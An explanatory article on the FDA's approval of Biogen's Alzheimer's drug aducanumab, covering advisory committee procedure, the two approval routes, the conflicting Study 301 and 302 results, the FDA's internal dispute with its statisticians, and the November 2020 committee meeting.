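# The FDA's approval of aducanumab against its advisory committee's November 2020 vote, and the resignations that followed

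## What FDA advisory committees do, and the two routes to drug approval

Aducanumab, which the US company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, approved it in June 2021. Seven months earlier, a committee of outside experts had advised the agency that the trial evidence for the drug was insufficient, and three of its members resigned after the approval. The FDA approved the drug on a different legal basis from the one it had asked the committee to consider. The dispute is therefore partly about Alzheimer's disease and partly about the procedural questions of what an expert committee is for and what a company has to prove before it can sell a drug.

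Alzheimer's disease slowly destroys memory and thinking, and eventually the ability to live without help. Fragments of a protein called amyloid beta collect between the brain's nerve cells in clumps called plaques. Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to amyloid and helps the body clear it; patients receive it by infusion into a vein, according to the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020). The drug was meant to slow patients' decline by reducing plaque. Plaque is a mark of the disease, but researchers had argued for decades about how far it is a cause, and a drug could clear plaque without helping the patient.

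### Who sits on an advisory committee

An FDA advisory committee is a standing group of people, mostly from outside the government, whom the agency consults in public on scientific questions. The FDA counts 33 of these committees, including one for medical devices that has 18 panels. The Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee reviewed aducanumab.

A committee usually has nine standing members, including the chair, who serve terms of one to four years. Most are physicians, researchers or statisticians. Anyone can nominate a candidate, and candidates can nominate themselves; on 30 September, the FDA (2026) opened a nationwide drive to fill vacancies. The agency can also add temporary members for a single meeting when the topic requires expertise that the standing members lack. The voters can therefore differ from the standing membership, and eleven people voted on aducanumab.

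Some members are chosen for their point of view as well as their expertise. A consumer representative needs ties to a consumer or community organization and enough training to follow trial data. The FDA (2025) recruits both voting and nonvoting consumer representatives. A patient representative joins as a temporary member and brings experience of the illness. According to the FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types*, the industry representative speaks for drug companies in general, not for any one firm, and never votes.

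Many of the scientists work in the field they advise on, often in trials that drug companies pay for. A federal criminal statute bars government employees, including part-time advisers, from taking part in matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. FDA staff therefore check members' investments, grants and consulting work before each meeting. A member with a conflict is either recused or given a waiver, which the agency can grant when its need for that person's expertise outweighs the conflict. A separate impartiality rule covers ties that would only look like conflicts. Recusal often excludes the people who helped run a drug's trials and therefore know it best.

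The screening seems to work less well for patient and consumer representatives. Millman (2026), in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*, describes a study by Genevieve Kanter and Toni Mankowitz of nearly 240 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At almost 40% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives had active ties to an advocacy group funded by drugmakers. At 11%, the money came from the company whose product was under review. Committees on nervous system drugs, such as aducanumab, had a consumer representative with ties to a drugmaker-funded group at 89% of their meetings. The figures do not show whether the ties changed anyone's vote. Members' disclosure forms do not emphasize such affiliations, and the FDA has no mechanism for publishing them.

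### How a meeting runs, and what the vote is worth

For the most part, the FDA decides for itself whether to call an advisory committee meeting. *Scope*, the opening rule in the federal regulations on these committees (eCFR), lets the Commissioner, who heads the agency, call one "as a matter of discretion", except for some matters that have their own rules. In practice, the director of the division reviewing the drug usually decides.

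A federal official approves the agenda and must attend the meeting, under the eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*. Another rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Administrative record of a public hearing before an advisory committee*, limits the committee's advice to matters in the record of its own proceedings. FDA staff also write the questions put to the committee, which matters because the wording can vary substantially even on the same regulatory issue. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found this variation in the minutes of drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021, which they reviewed for *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. Some committees voted on whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks, others on whether the FDA should delay approval until more trial results came in. Nobody has properly measured how much the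 wording affects the votes.

Before the meeting, members receive briefing papers in which the company and the FDA's reviewers present and interpret the trial data. The public sees these papers only shortly before the meeting. For the aducanumab meeting on 6 November 2020, the agency promised to post them at least two business days ahead. It had announced the meeting in late September, giving much more than the required 15 days' notice. Written comments that arrived by 23 October went to the committee, while later ones went only to the FDA.

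Advisory committee meetings follow a fixed order. The company presents, then the FDA's reviewers present, members question both, the public speaks, and the committee discusses and votes. The chair must give both sides a balanced hearing and leave enough time for deliberation. The November 2020 meeting took place by video because of the pandemic, from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Members had watched recorded presentations in advance, and the public had about an hour, with a lottery for speaking slots if too many people signed up. A majority of the voting members present decides each question, and any voting member can file a separate report with a minority view.

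Advisory committee votes do not bind the FDA. Under section 14.5 of Title 21, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, a committee provides "advice and recommendations", and the Commissioner has "sole discretion concerning action to be taken" on anything it considers. The agency usually acts in line with the votes (88% of the time in the count by Daval and colleagues), and it cites favorable votes in public when it wants to support a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of the 30 current and former members interviewed, a small sample, gave voting the highest possible score for importance. A committee's power is mostly reputational, because the FDA can overrule it freely but people who watched the meeting will know that it did.

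### Traditional approval and substantial evidence

A company that wants to sell a drug must give the FDA "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would allow qualified experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims. The test depends on expert judgment, but the FDA applies it and need not ask a committee. A well-controlled trial compares the drug with an alternative, typically a placebo, and normally assigns patients at random and hides from patients and doctors who is getting which. This design is meant to separate the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation (FDA, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, 2026).

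For traditional approval, the effect is normally clinical, meaning that patients feel better, function better or live longer. In its draft questions for the November committee, *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee (PCNS) Meeting* (2020), the FDA said that companies "generally" meet the standard with two trials. One large trial at many sites could also be enough if its evidence on death, irreversible harm or the prevention of serious disease was about as strong as that from two smaller trials.

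The case for requiring a second trial is mainly statistical. At the usual threshold, a one-sided significance level of 0.025, an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 1 in 1,600. How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs being tested work. Suppose that one in ten does, and that a trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. If 1,000 drugs each went through a single trial, 90 effective drugs and about 22 ineffective ones would pass, so a fifth of the apparent successes would be false. If two trials were required, 81 effective drugs and, on average, less than one ineffective drug would pass. These inputs are invented, but the FDA makes the same point in its draft guidance, which says that one trial at the usual threshold may not guard well enough against a false positive when a drug's prior chance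 of working is low. Alzheimer's disease looks like such a field because so many drugs for it have failed.

The two-trial norm was never absolute, and the FDA has since moved away from it. The statute also allows one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had a single pivotal trial behind them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets the agency's June 2026 draft guidance as making one trial with confirmatory evidence the new default. The draft still warns that if one good trial finds no effect, precisely enough to rule out a meaningful one, it can cast doubt on a positive trial unless there is a "clear and compelling explanation" for the difference. That warning is directly relevant to aducanumab, whose two large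 trials had the same design but different results.

### Accelerated approval and surrogate endpoints

Some benefits of a drug take years to show up. Strokes are uncommon enough in any one year that a trial counting them has to follow many people for a long time, whereas blood pressure responds quickly. Trials of many different drugs have found that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so the FDA accepts a fall in blood pressure in place of a count of strokes, as its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains. Blood pressure is here a surrogate endpoint, meaning a laboratory reading, scan or other marker that "is not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit", in the statutory words at the head of the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*.

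The link between blood pressure and stroke is so well established that lowering blood pressure can support a drug's traditional approval. Most surrogate markers lack such strong evidence. If a marker is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, it can support accelerated approval, a route that the FDA created in 1992 and Congress wrote into statute in 1997. A marker with weaker evidence than that supports neither kind of approval. The FDA sets out these grades in its draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), along with the factors it considers when grading a marker: how well scientists understand the disease, whether the marker tracks patients' outcomes over time, and whether other drugs that changed the marker also helped people. A plausible explanation is not enough, since drugs that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, did not bring the heart benefits that researchers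 expected.

| | Traditional approval | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs | Any | Drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions that improve on existing treatment |
| What trials must show | A benefit that patients can feel, or an effect on a validated surrogate | An effect on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit, or on an early clinical measure |
| How certain | Substantial evidence of that benefit or effect | Substantial evidence of the effect on the surrogate or early measure, plus a judgment that the benefit will follow |
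| What the company owes afterwards | No further proof of benefit, though the FDA can require safety studies | A confirmatory trial, progress reports, and a label that admits the uncertainty |

The statutory standard of proof is the same on both routes, as the FDA states explicitly, although people often describe accelerated approval as having a lower one. Accelerated approval does add uncertainty about whether a drug's effect on a marker will benefit patients. When the FDA issued its accelerated approval rule in 1992, it conceded that whether an endpoint is reasonably likely to predict benefit is "inevitably a matter of judgment". It also said that a measurable effect in the body is not enough by itself to meet the test. The version of the rule for biological products such as aducanumab, which FindLaw reproduces, likewise requires evidence that ties the surrogate to a clinical benefit.

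A company that receives accelerated approval must still run a confirmatory trial. Until the results are in, patients may be taking on a drug's risks for no benefit. The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the trial fails, if the company needlessly delays it, if other evidence counts against the drug's safety or effectiveness, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. Congress strengthened these powers in December 2022, after the aducanumab approval. The agency can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it must set the conditions for the trial by the day of approval.

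### Why an answer on one route can leave the other open

The traditional route to approval depends on whether aducanumab's trials showed that it slowed mental decline. The accelerated route depends on whether the drug removes plaque and whether removing plaque is reasonably likely to slow decline. Experts could answer no to the first question and yes to the second without contradicting themselves. For example, suppose a drug reliably lowered blood pressure before anyone had established that doing so prevents strokes, and one of its two stroke trials succeeded while the other failed. Experts could reasonably say that the trials didn't prove the drug prevents strokes, but that lower blood pressure was reasonably likely to mean fewer strokes.

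The answers are related, though. If trial patients lose their plaque but do no better, that is evidence against plaque as a surrogate. The FDA says the strongest support for a surrogate typically comes from trials in which a bigger change in the marker goes with a bigger improvement in patients. If the agency had asked, the committee would have had a good deal to say about whether amyloid predicts clinical benefit, because it had just examined aducanumab's clinical results.

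The draft questions for November contained four votes, none of them on whether amyloid was an acceptable surrogate. The closest was on whether Biogen had presented "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology", meaning evidence that the drug changes the biology of the disease. Under the 1992 rule, a yes vote on that question would not have made amyloid an acceptable surrogate. The FDA can consult an advisory committee about whether a surrogate is good enough, and its 2024 draft guidance mentions the option, but the choice is the agency's.

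## From the stopped trials to the panel's briefing papers, March 2019 to November 2020

In June 2019, the FDA's neurology staff listed accelerated approval based on plaque removal, a surrogate endpoint, as one of five possible outcomes for aducanumab. By October 2019 they were pointing Biogen toward traditional approval instead, and the advisory committee's voting questions and briefing papers of November 2020 followed from that choice.

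Most of the internal record became public only in December 2022, when staff of two US House committees (Oversight, and Energy and Commerce), both then chaired by Democrats, published the results of an 18-month investigation into the drug's approval and price. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), draws on more than 500,000 pages of documents from the FDA and Biogen and on briefings by FDA officials. A companion volume, *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), reproduces some of the FDA's own papers, including an internal review of the agency's dealings with Biogen, which the FDA's Office of Medical Policy finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval. The House staff wrote as critics, and the Office of Medical Policy was judging its own colleagues. The House staff also took much of their account of the FDA's internal dispute from the review, so where the two agree,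 the report often does not independently confirm the review.

### Two large trials and a small one

Biogen ran two late-stage trials of the same design, Study 301 (ENGAGE) and Study 302 (EMERGE), at 348 sites in 20 countries. Study 301 treated 1,647 people and Study 302 treated 1,638. The patients were 50 to 85 years old, had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and had amyloid plaque on a brain scan. In each trial, equal numbers were randomly assigned to receive placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks for 76 weeks.

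The main outcome was the change in score on the CDR-SB (Clinical Dementia Rating, Sum of Boxes) after 78 weeks. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The ratings add up to a score between 0 and 18, and the smallest step in any area is half a point. Biogen expected placebo patients to worsen by about 2 points. It made the trials large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect if the drug cut this decline by a quarter, or half a point.

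Much of the later argument was about the doses, which depended on whether a patient carried APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. About two-thirds of the patients did. Carriers are also more prone to ARIA (amyloid-related imaging abnormalities), the brain swelling or bleeding that shows up on scans of some patients on the drug, so Biogen at first gave them lower doses. In the high-dose group, noncarriers worked up to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while carriers stopped at 6. The low doses were 6 for noncarriers and 3 for carriers. An amendment in 2016 let patients who had paused treatment because of ARIA resume at the same dose and continue to higher ones. In March 2017, once the risk to carriers looked manageable, Biogen amended both protocols to let high-dose carriers go up to 10 as well.

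Study 301 had started a month before Study 302 and enrolled about 200 more patients by the time of the 2017 amendment, so the change came too late for more of its carriers. The resulting gap in exposure was modest. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29% of patients in Study 302 achieved full dosing, compared with 22% in Study 301.

Study 103 (PRIME) was an earlier and much smaller trial. It had 196 patients, according to *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposed the approval. (A BLA is the application a company files to sell a biological drug.) Biogen designed the trial mainly to test safety, at doses between 1 and 10 milligrams per kilogram, and its measures of mental decline were exploratory. Higher doses cleared more plaque, and patients on the highest dose declined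 less on the CDR-SB than those on placebo.

### Why the futility analysis stopped both trials

Biogen had planned from the start to check the two large trials about halfway through, so that patients would not spend years on a drug that was going to fail. This check, called a futility analysis, estimates a trial's conditional power, which is the chance that the trial will end with a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about later results. Biogen would consider the trials futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials.

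The analysis used data up to 26 December 2018, when about half the patients had been in the trials long enough to reach week 78. The high-dose group had declined 18% less than the placebo group in Study 302 but 15% more in Study 301. To predict the remaining results, the statisticians pooled the two trials, because identical trials of the same drug should have similar effects and a pooled estimate is usually steadier than either alone. The 18% benefit and 15% harm averaged out to almost nothing, so the statisticians predicted hardly any effect in the remaining data from either trial. With that forecast, Study 302's early benefit was not enough for a significant final result, and Study 301's early results were already poor. Conditional power fell below the threshold throughout, the independent committee monitoring the data recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019.

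Biogen later redid the calculation, predicting each trial's outcome from its own results. This gave the high dose in Study 302 a 59% chance of success and the high dose in Study 301 none. Since the stopping rule required every dose in both trials to fall below 20%, neither trial would have stopped. But 59% is only somewhat better than even odds, and Biogen did this calculation after it knew that the trials' results had diverged.

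The trials had continued to collect blinded data for almost three months between the December cutoff and the announcement. Biogen's final analysis included all data up to 20 March 2019, 65% more observations than the futility analysis had used.

| High dose compared with placebo | Study 302 | Study 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Decline on CDR-SB, interim data | 18% less | 15% more |
| Decline on CDR-SB, final data | 0.39 points less (22%) | 0.03 points more (2%) |
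| 95% confidence interval | 0.09 to 0.69 points less | 0.26 points less to 0.33 points more |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.83 |
| Amyloid plaque | Large reduction | Large reduction, about a sixth smaller than in Study 302 |

The low dose did not differ significantly from placebo in either trial, though the results favored the drug by a similar amount in both. In Study 301, the low dose did slightly better than the high dose, even though the drug's effect is supposed to grow with exposure. Study 302's high-dose group also did significantly better than placebo on three secondary measures of thinking and daily functioning, while Study 301's high-dose group did not on any.

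The later data looked different because there was more of it, the high-dose results had improved in both trials, and Biogen was now analyzing Study 302 by itself instead of relying on a forecast that also used data from Study 301. Placebo patients in Study 302 worsened by 1.74 points on average and high-dose patients by 1.35. In absolute terms this difference was small, less than the smallest possible change on any one of the scale's six ratings. A small average difference can still matter if some patients benefit a lot and others not at all, and the FDA's clinical staff regarded any change on the scale as meaningful.

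The FDA also checked whether Biogen had looked at the unblinded results and then chosen a favorable analysis. It audited sites common to the two trials and found no sign of improper data handling, according to minutes that the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees released. The final analysis also left out data gathered after the trials' end became public.

### Five options, and the turn to traditional approval

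At a conference in Philadelphia in May 2019, Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, described the new findings to Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's review of neurology drugs. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. The FDA later told the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees that such conversations are common at scientific conferences.

The formal meeting took place on 14 June. Dunn's staff, who became the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, called Study 302 exceptionally persuasive on several measures, provided that stopping it early had not distorted the results. Dunn thought it might be "a home run". They laid out five places where the analysis could end up:

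1. The evidence is adequate to conclude that aducanumab does not work.
2. Study 302 establishes that the drug works and Study 301 supports it, so the FDA grants traditional approval.
3. Study 302 establishes that the drug works. Study 301 does not support it, but the FDA understands that trial well enough to dismiss it and grants traditional approval.
4. The FDA grants accelerated approval because the drug has a persuasive effect on amyloid and the clinical results make a benefit reasonably likely.
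5. The results suggest a benefit but cannot establish one, so Biogen runs another trial.

Options 4 and 5 both lead to another trial and differ mainly in whether patients can get the drug before the results are in. Options 2 and 3 treat the question of benefit as settled, so to choose either one the FDA needed some explanation of why Study 301 had failed.

The agency proposed looking for one with Biogen in a joint working group. At its first meeting, on 2 July 2019, the group set out to determine which of the five options the data supported. Tristan Massie, a statistical reviewer from the Office of Biostatistics, was one of three FDA staff on its leadership team, which was to hold calls with Biogen twice a week.

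The group first examined whether stopping the trials early had made their data uninterpretable. It "virtually completed" both trials by simulating the scores that the missing visits might have produced, and FDA staff concluded that the data were usable. The group then tried to explain the results of Study 301. It reasoned that if the drug worked, some patients in Study 301 should resemble those who had done well in Study 302, and should have done well too. It focused on patients who had received many uninterrupted doses of 10 milligrams per kilogram.

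This is a reasonable way to generate an explanation, but it starts by assuming that Study 302 was right. Public Citizen's main scientific complaint was that the group should have started by assuming instead that the drug did nothing and Study 302 was a false positive, especially since, by its count, 22 earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed.

By the end of September, Dunn thought the FDA had what it needed to choose a path. At another formal meeting on 21 October 2019, FDA staff told Biogen that option 2, option 3 or a hybrid of the two best fitted the evidence. They also said Study 301 could not serve as independent evidence that the drug worked, which leaves something close to option 3. Biogen announced the next day that it would apply for approval.

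Option 4 was probably dropped at this point because it seemed unnecessary, though this is an inference. If Study 302 had really shown slower mental decline, the FDA did not need a surrogate endpoint. The option returned only in April 2021, after the case for traditional approval had run into trouble inside the agency.

### How the statisticians dropped out

The Office of Biostatistics had already reached a different view. In September 2019 Massie presented the drug at one of the office's internal seminars and concluded that it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. Leaders of the office attended, but the neurology team did not. The following month, the neurology team steered Biogen toward traditional approval. The Office of Medical Policy found no evidence that the two sides discussed their different assessments that month.

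Around the same time, the statisticians were no longer invited to the working group's meetings. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees report that this happened after the statisticians had raised concerns about the analyses, which could suggest a punishment. The internal review that the committees cite gives a more ordinary explanation. The second wave focused on how outcomes varied with exposure to the drug, and the clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, had a background in that kind of work. According to Massie, the neurology team told the statisticians that it no longer needed them. The two accounts are compatible, and the review doesn't show that the concerns caused the exclusion.

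The timing is also a little unclear. The Office of Medical Policy dates the statisticians' reduced role to around October 2019, but also reports that the neurology team considered the second wave complete by the meeting that month. The statisticians may therefore have missed most of it. Some of this work was statistical. Massie had suggested propensity score matching, which pairs treated patients with similar untreated ones, and the team used it without consulting him on the final details.

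The statisticians still attended the formal meetings with Biogen and voiced reservations. The neurology team seems to have taken the reservations as general discomfort with exploratory analysis rather than opposition to approval.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and the FDA aimed to decide by December, sooner than even a priority review required. According to the statisticians, Dunn told them at a planning meeting on 22 July to concentrate on Study 302 and said that they did not have to review Study 301. Their division's director thought that their job was to judge all the evidence. Krudys complained that the statistical review was untraditional because it did not focus mainly on Study 302. The scope of the review settled a large part of the scientific question, because excluding Study 301 would leave only one trial, with a p-value of 0.012.

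### What the two offices disagreed about

Massie's basic objection was to singling out the successful trial after seeing both results. If a company runs two independent trials of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a significant result in either direction, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the figure Massie gave. The chance of at least one significant result in the drug's favor is about 5%, twice the 2.5% for a single trial. Treating the successful trial as the only one hides this higher risk of a false positive. Study 301 was also a large randomized trial, and its result was in the opposite direction.

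The Office of Neuroscience replied that it was not ignoring Study 301, because it could explain that trial's result. It said that fewer patients had received sustained high doses in Study 301 than in Study 302, and that those patients seemed to do about as well as their counterparts in Study 302. Study 301's high-dose group also included a handful of patients with unusually fast decline, who worsened the group's average. The office added that Study 302's result was consistent across four clinical measures and nearly every subgroup of patients.

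The results in noncarriers are a serious problem for the dose explanation. Noncarriers could go up to 10 milligrams per kilogram from the beginning, and on the whole they received more of the drug than carriers did. If exposure were the key, they should have benefited most. But Massie's analysis of Study 302, reported in *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, showed that noncarriers did no better than placebo and that the apparent benefit was confined to carriers. Subgroup results are noisy, so this does not prove that the drug failed in noncarriers. But the Office of Neuroscience was relying on subgroups too, and sorting patients by doses received, as it did, gives up some of the protection of randomization. The number of full doses patients manage to take depends partly on how they fare during the trial, whereas their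 APOE type is set before it begins.

Massie also suggested that Study 302 may have succeeded because its placebo group happened to do badly. Average decline on placebo was 1.51 points among patients enrolled before the 2017 amendment and 1.75 points among those enrolled after it, while decline in the high-dose group barely changed. If higher doses had produced the benefit, one would expect the patients receiving them to decline less. All four clinical measures compare the same patients, so an unlucky placebo group would make the drug look better on all of them, and their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Biogen's analysis found that the shift in placebo decline had a minimal effect.

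Side effects may also have compromised the trials' blinding. About a third of the high-dose group developed ARIA, which meant extra scans and sometimes a pause in treatment, so these patients and some of their doctors could guess that they were on the drug. The CDR-SB relies on what patients and families report, which hope could plausibly influence. Biogen had kept the clinicians who did the ratings unaware of ARIA, and leaving out scores recorded after an episode did not change the overall result. Massie replied that leaving them out unbalances the groups, and the available data could not settle the dispute.

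The offices even disagreed about the plan for statistical testing. Massie held that once the low dose had failed in Study 302, the results on the secondary measures no longer counted. Biogen held that the high dose had always been the target and could be tested even if the low dose failed. Both offices also had to work with missing data. Almost half the patients had no score at week 78, the only time point at which the drug showed a significant effect on the main measure.

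Study 103 did not resolve the question either. In that trial, noncarriers did better than carriers, the reverse of Study 302, and patients on 3 milligrams per kilogram did better than those on 6. When Massie excluded patients who had started standard Alzheimer's drugs during the trial, the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.1. He also objected that Biogen had compared the 10-milligram group with a pool of placebo patients, some of whom could never have been assigned that dose. He recommended option 5, a new trial completed as planned.

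### A briefing document written with the company

The FDA and the company normally prepare separate briefing documents for an advisory committee. In 2019 the agency's cancer office began experimenting with joint documents so that members would not have to read the same facts twice. It had used them nine times, and its staff told the Office of Medical Policy that they would hesitate to use one when FDA reviewers disagreed. The Office of Neuroscience chose a joint document for aducanumab anyway, which Biogen pointed out was the first in the neurology division.

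The FDA and Biogen drafted the briefing document together over several months, and Biogen saw the FDA's responses to its arguments while it was still writing those arguments. On 9 October 2020 the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph that agency staff had drafted for the FDA's section into Biogen's own. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found the paragraph in Biogen's section of the final version. Advisory committee members reading it would have thought Biogen had written it.

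The statisticians did not help draft the joint document. They learned of it when a draft arrived, two or three days before their comments were due. The neurology team made several changes in response to those comments. About ten days before the deadline for the whole package, Massie supplied a separate review, and the Office of Neuroscience says it did not grasp how deep the disagreement went until then. The statisticians say they had been raising the same issues with Biogen and the neurology team all along. Dunn recalled contacting the leaders of Massie's division to discuss the review, but the division's director did not recall any such meeting.

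Under FDA policy, when one discipline cannot accept a pending decision, the dispute is supposed to go up the management chain, if necessary to the head of the agency's drug center. This dispute stopped well short of the center's head. The director of the Office of New Drugs, which oversees the Office of Neuroscience, first heard of it at about the time the papers were due. Both reviewers acknowledged that postponing the committee meeting would have been very difficult with a decision expected in December. On 23 October, after the package had been filed, Massie and Krudys presented their opposing conclusions at another internal seminar, which might have changed the papers if it had been held a month earlier.

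The FDA posted the documents on 4 November, two days before the meeting. The main part ran to 139 pages, mostly Biogen's arguments, with boxes in which the FDA gave its position, usually agreement. In one box the FDA called the results of Study 302 "highly persuasive", and in another it concluded that the explanations for Study 301 left that persuasiveness largely intact. Krudys's favorable review was the first appendix. Massie's review came last, starting on about page 246, and was headed only "Appendix 2". Massie found "no convincing evidence" that the drug delayed decline. These quotations come from a Public Citizen letter that reproduces the briefing papers at length but is wrong that the trials stopped at half their planned enrollment (recruitment had finished in July 2018).

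The voting questions had the same slant. In its *Draft Questions* (2020), the FDA stated as a premise that Study 302 provided the primary evidence of effectiveness. It then asked whether that trial, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", was strong evidence that the drug worked. The last vote was on whether the exploratory analyses made it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence. In effect, these questions put option 3 to a vote, in much the same terms Dunn had reportedly used to tell the statisticians how to divide their work. The committee could reject that option but had no vote on options 4 and 5. Several members would object to the framing.

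### The FDA's defense, and its own finding

After the meeting, Public Citizen asked the FDA to bar staff who advise a company before it applies from reviewing its application. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, refused, arguing that such a firewall would delay drug development and harm public health, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Woodcock Rejects Firewall Between Presubmission Advice And Application Review*. Her argument has some merit, because reviewers who know a drug well can stop a company from running a useless trial, and FDA guidance encourages them to talk to companies early.

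The Office of Medical Policy defended the collaboration on similar grounds. It argued that patients badly needed a treatment, that one positive and one negative trial called for an explanation, and that the five options showed Dunn's team had not made up its mind, since one was that the drug did not work. It concluded that the contacts before the application were appropriate, although their extent "exceeded the norm in some respects". The House staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year before Biogen applied. Nobody knows the full number, because the FDA did not consistently archive its records and Biogen kept the notes of the working meetings. The staff also objected that Dunn's team had committed itself to the joint effort on 14 June 2019, before anyone had done the analyses needed to tell whether Study 302 was strongly positive.

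The five options are decent evidence of an open mind in June 2019, but weaker evidence of one in October 2020. By then the same people had spent more than a year developing an explanation for Study 301 with the company that stood to gain from it, for most of that time without the statisticians taking part.

The Office of Medical Policy wrote that, given the disagreement between the two offices, a joint briefing document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance". It found that the document did not appear to give the two views equal weight, and that placing the statistical review in an appendix added to the impression of imbalance. It recommended that the FDA use joint documents only when its own reviewers agree. The office based its conclusions on the written record and interviews with six FDA officials. In August 2022 the agency told the House staff that it was still implementing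 the recommendations.

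## The meeting of 6 November 2020

On Friday, 6 November 2020, ten of the committee's 11 voting members said that Study 302 could not serve as the primary evidence for aducanumab, and one was uncertain, although Biogen and the Office of Neuroscience had both argued for the trial. Several members were nearly as unhappy with the way the FDA had presented the evidence as with the evidence itself.

### Who voted, and who was missing

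The FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2020) lists seven standing members and four temporary members with votes. Nathan Fountain, an epilepsy specialist at the University of Virginia, chaired the meeting. The other standing members were Caleb Alexander, a Johns Hopkins epidemiologist who works on drug safety; Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard physician and lawyer who studies drug approval; Richard Kryscio, a statistician at the University of Kentucky; Chiadi Onyike, a geriatric psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins; Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis; and Dawndra Jones, a nursing executive who was the consumer representative. For this meeting, the FDA added Scott Emerson, an emeritus professor of biostatistics at the University of Washington; Madhav Thambisetty, a physician and neuroscientist at the National Institute on Aging; John Duda, a Parkinson's disease specialist; and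 Richard Hoffmann, a retired pharmacist and Parkinson's advocate who was the patient representative. Michael Gold of the drug company AbbVie was the nonvoting industry representative.

Judging by their credentials, the members of this group knew more about trials and statistics than about dementia. That could have made it harder for them to judge what half a point on a dementia scale means to a family, but most of the argument that day was statistical.

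David Knopman, a Mayo Clinic neurologist and committee member, did not take part. He had been an investigator in the aducanumab trials, a tie that normally leads to recusal, though the roster gives no reason for his absence. He and two colleagues published a critique of the trials days before the meeting, and he wrote to the FDA that the evidence of benefit was "terribly weak". He wanted a third trial, and thought it would need only several hundred patients if the drug's benefits were truly substantial. Michelle Mielke, a Mayo epidemiologist whose term began in February 2020 according to the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Roster*, is also missing from the November list, again with no reason given.

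The four FDA officials listed as participants all came from the Office of Neuroscience. Tristan Massie, the statistician who had recommended against approval, was not among them.

### What the committee heard

Members received recorded presentations in advance, including narrated slides by Massie. At the meeting, Biogen presented and Billy Dunn was the FDA's only presenter, according to *Flaws Of ‘Virtual’ Advisory Committees Highlighted At Aducanumab Panel*, an article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet.

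Biogen argued that Study 302 showed the drug worked and that Study 103 supported it. It blamed the failure of Study 301 on too little exposure to the full dose and on a chance excess of patients whose disease progressed fast. It also cited the large drop in plaque and hints of a decline in tangles of tau, another protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The tau results came from tiny subsets of patients who had undergone extra scans or lumbar punctures. Dunn took much the same position, and committee members thought his talk repeated the company's.

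Massie's slides presented the case against approval from his written review. He warned that simulating the missing end of a trial, as the FDA and Biogen had done, always leaves more uncertainty than completing it. Committee members repeatedly cited his review during questions, and at least three thanked him in their closing remarks.

Most of the patients and caregivers who spoke in the public hearing wanted the FDA to approve the drug. Jim Taylor said that his wife, Geri, had declined extremely slowly during four years in an aducanumab trial and then much faster once the trial stopped, The Washington Post reported. The Alzheimer's Association, a patient organization, argued that another trial would delay access by four years. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, opposed approval, warning that it could make it harder to recruit patients for trials of other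 Alzheimer's drugs because many would prefer an approved drug to an experimental one. Public Citizen also testified against approval. By contrast with the hearing, the written comments on the FDA's website were two to one against approval, and neurologists wrote most of the critical ones.

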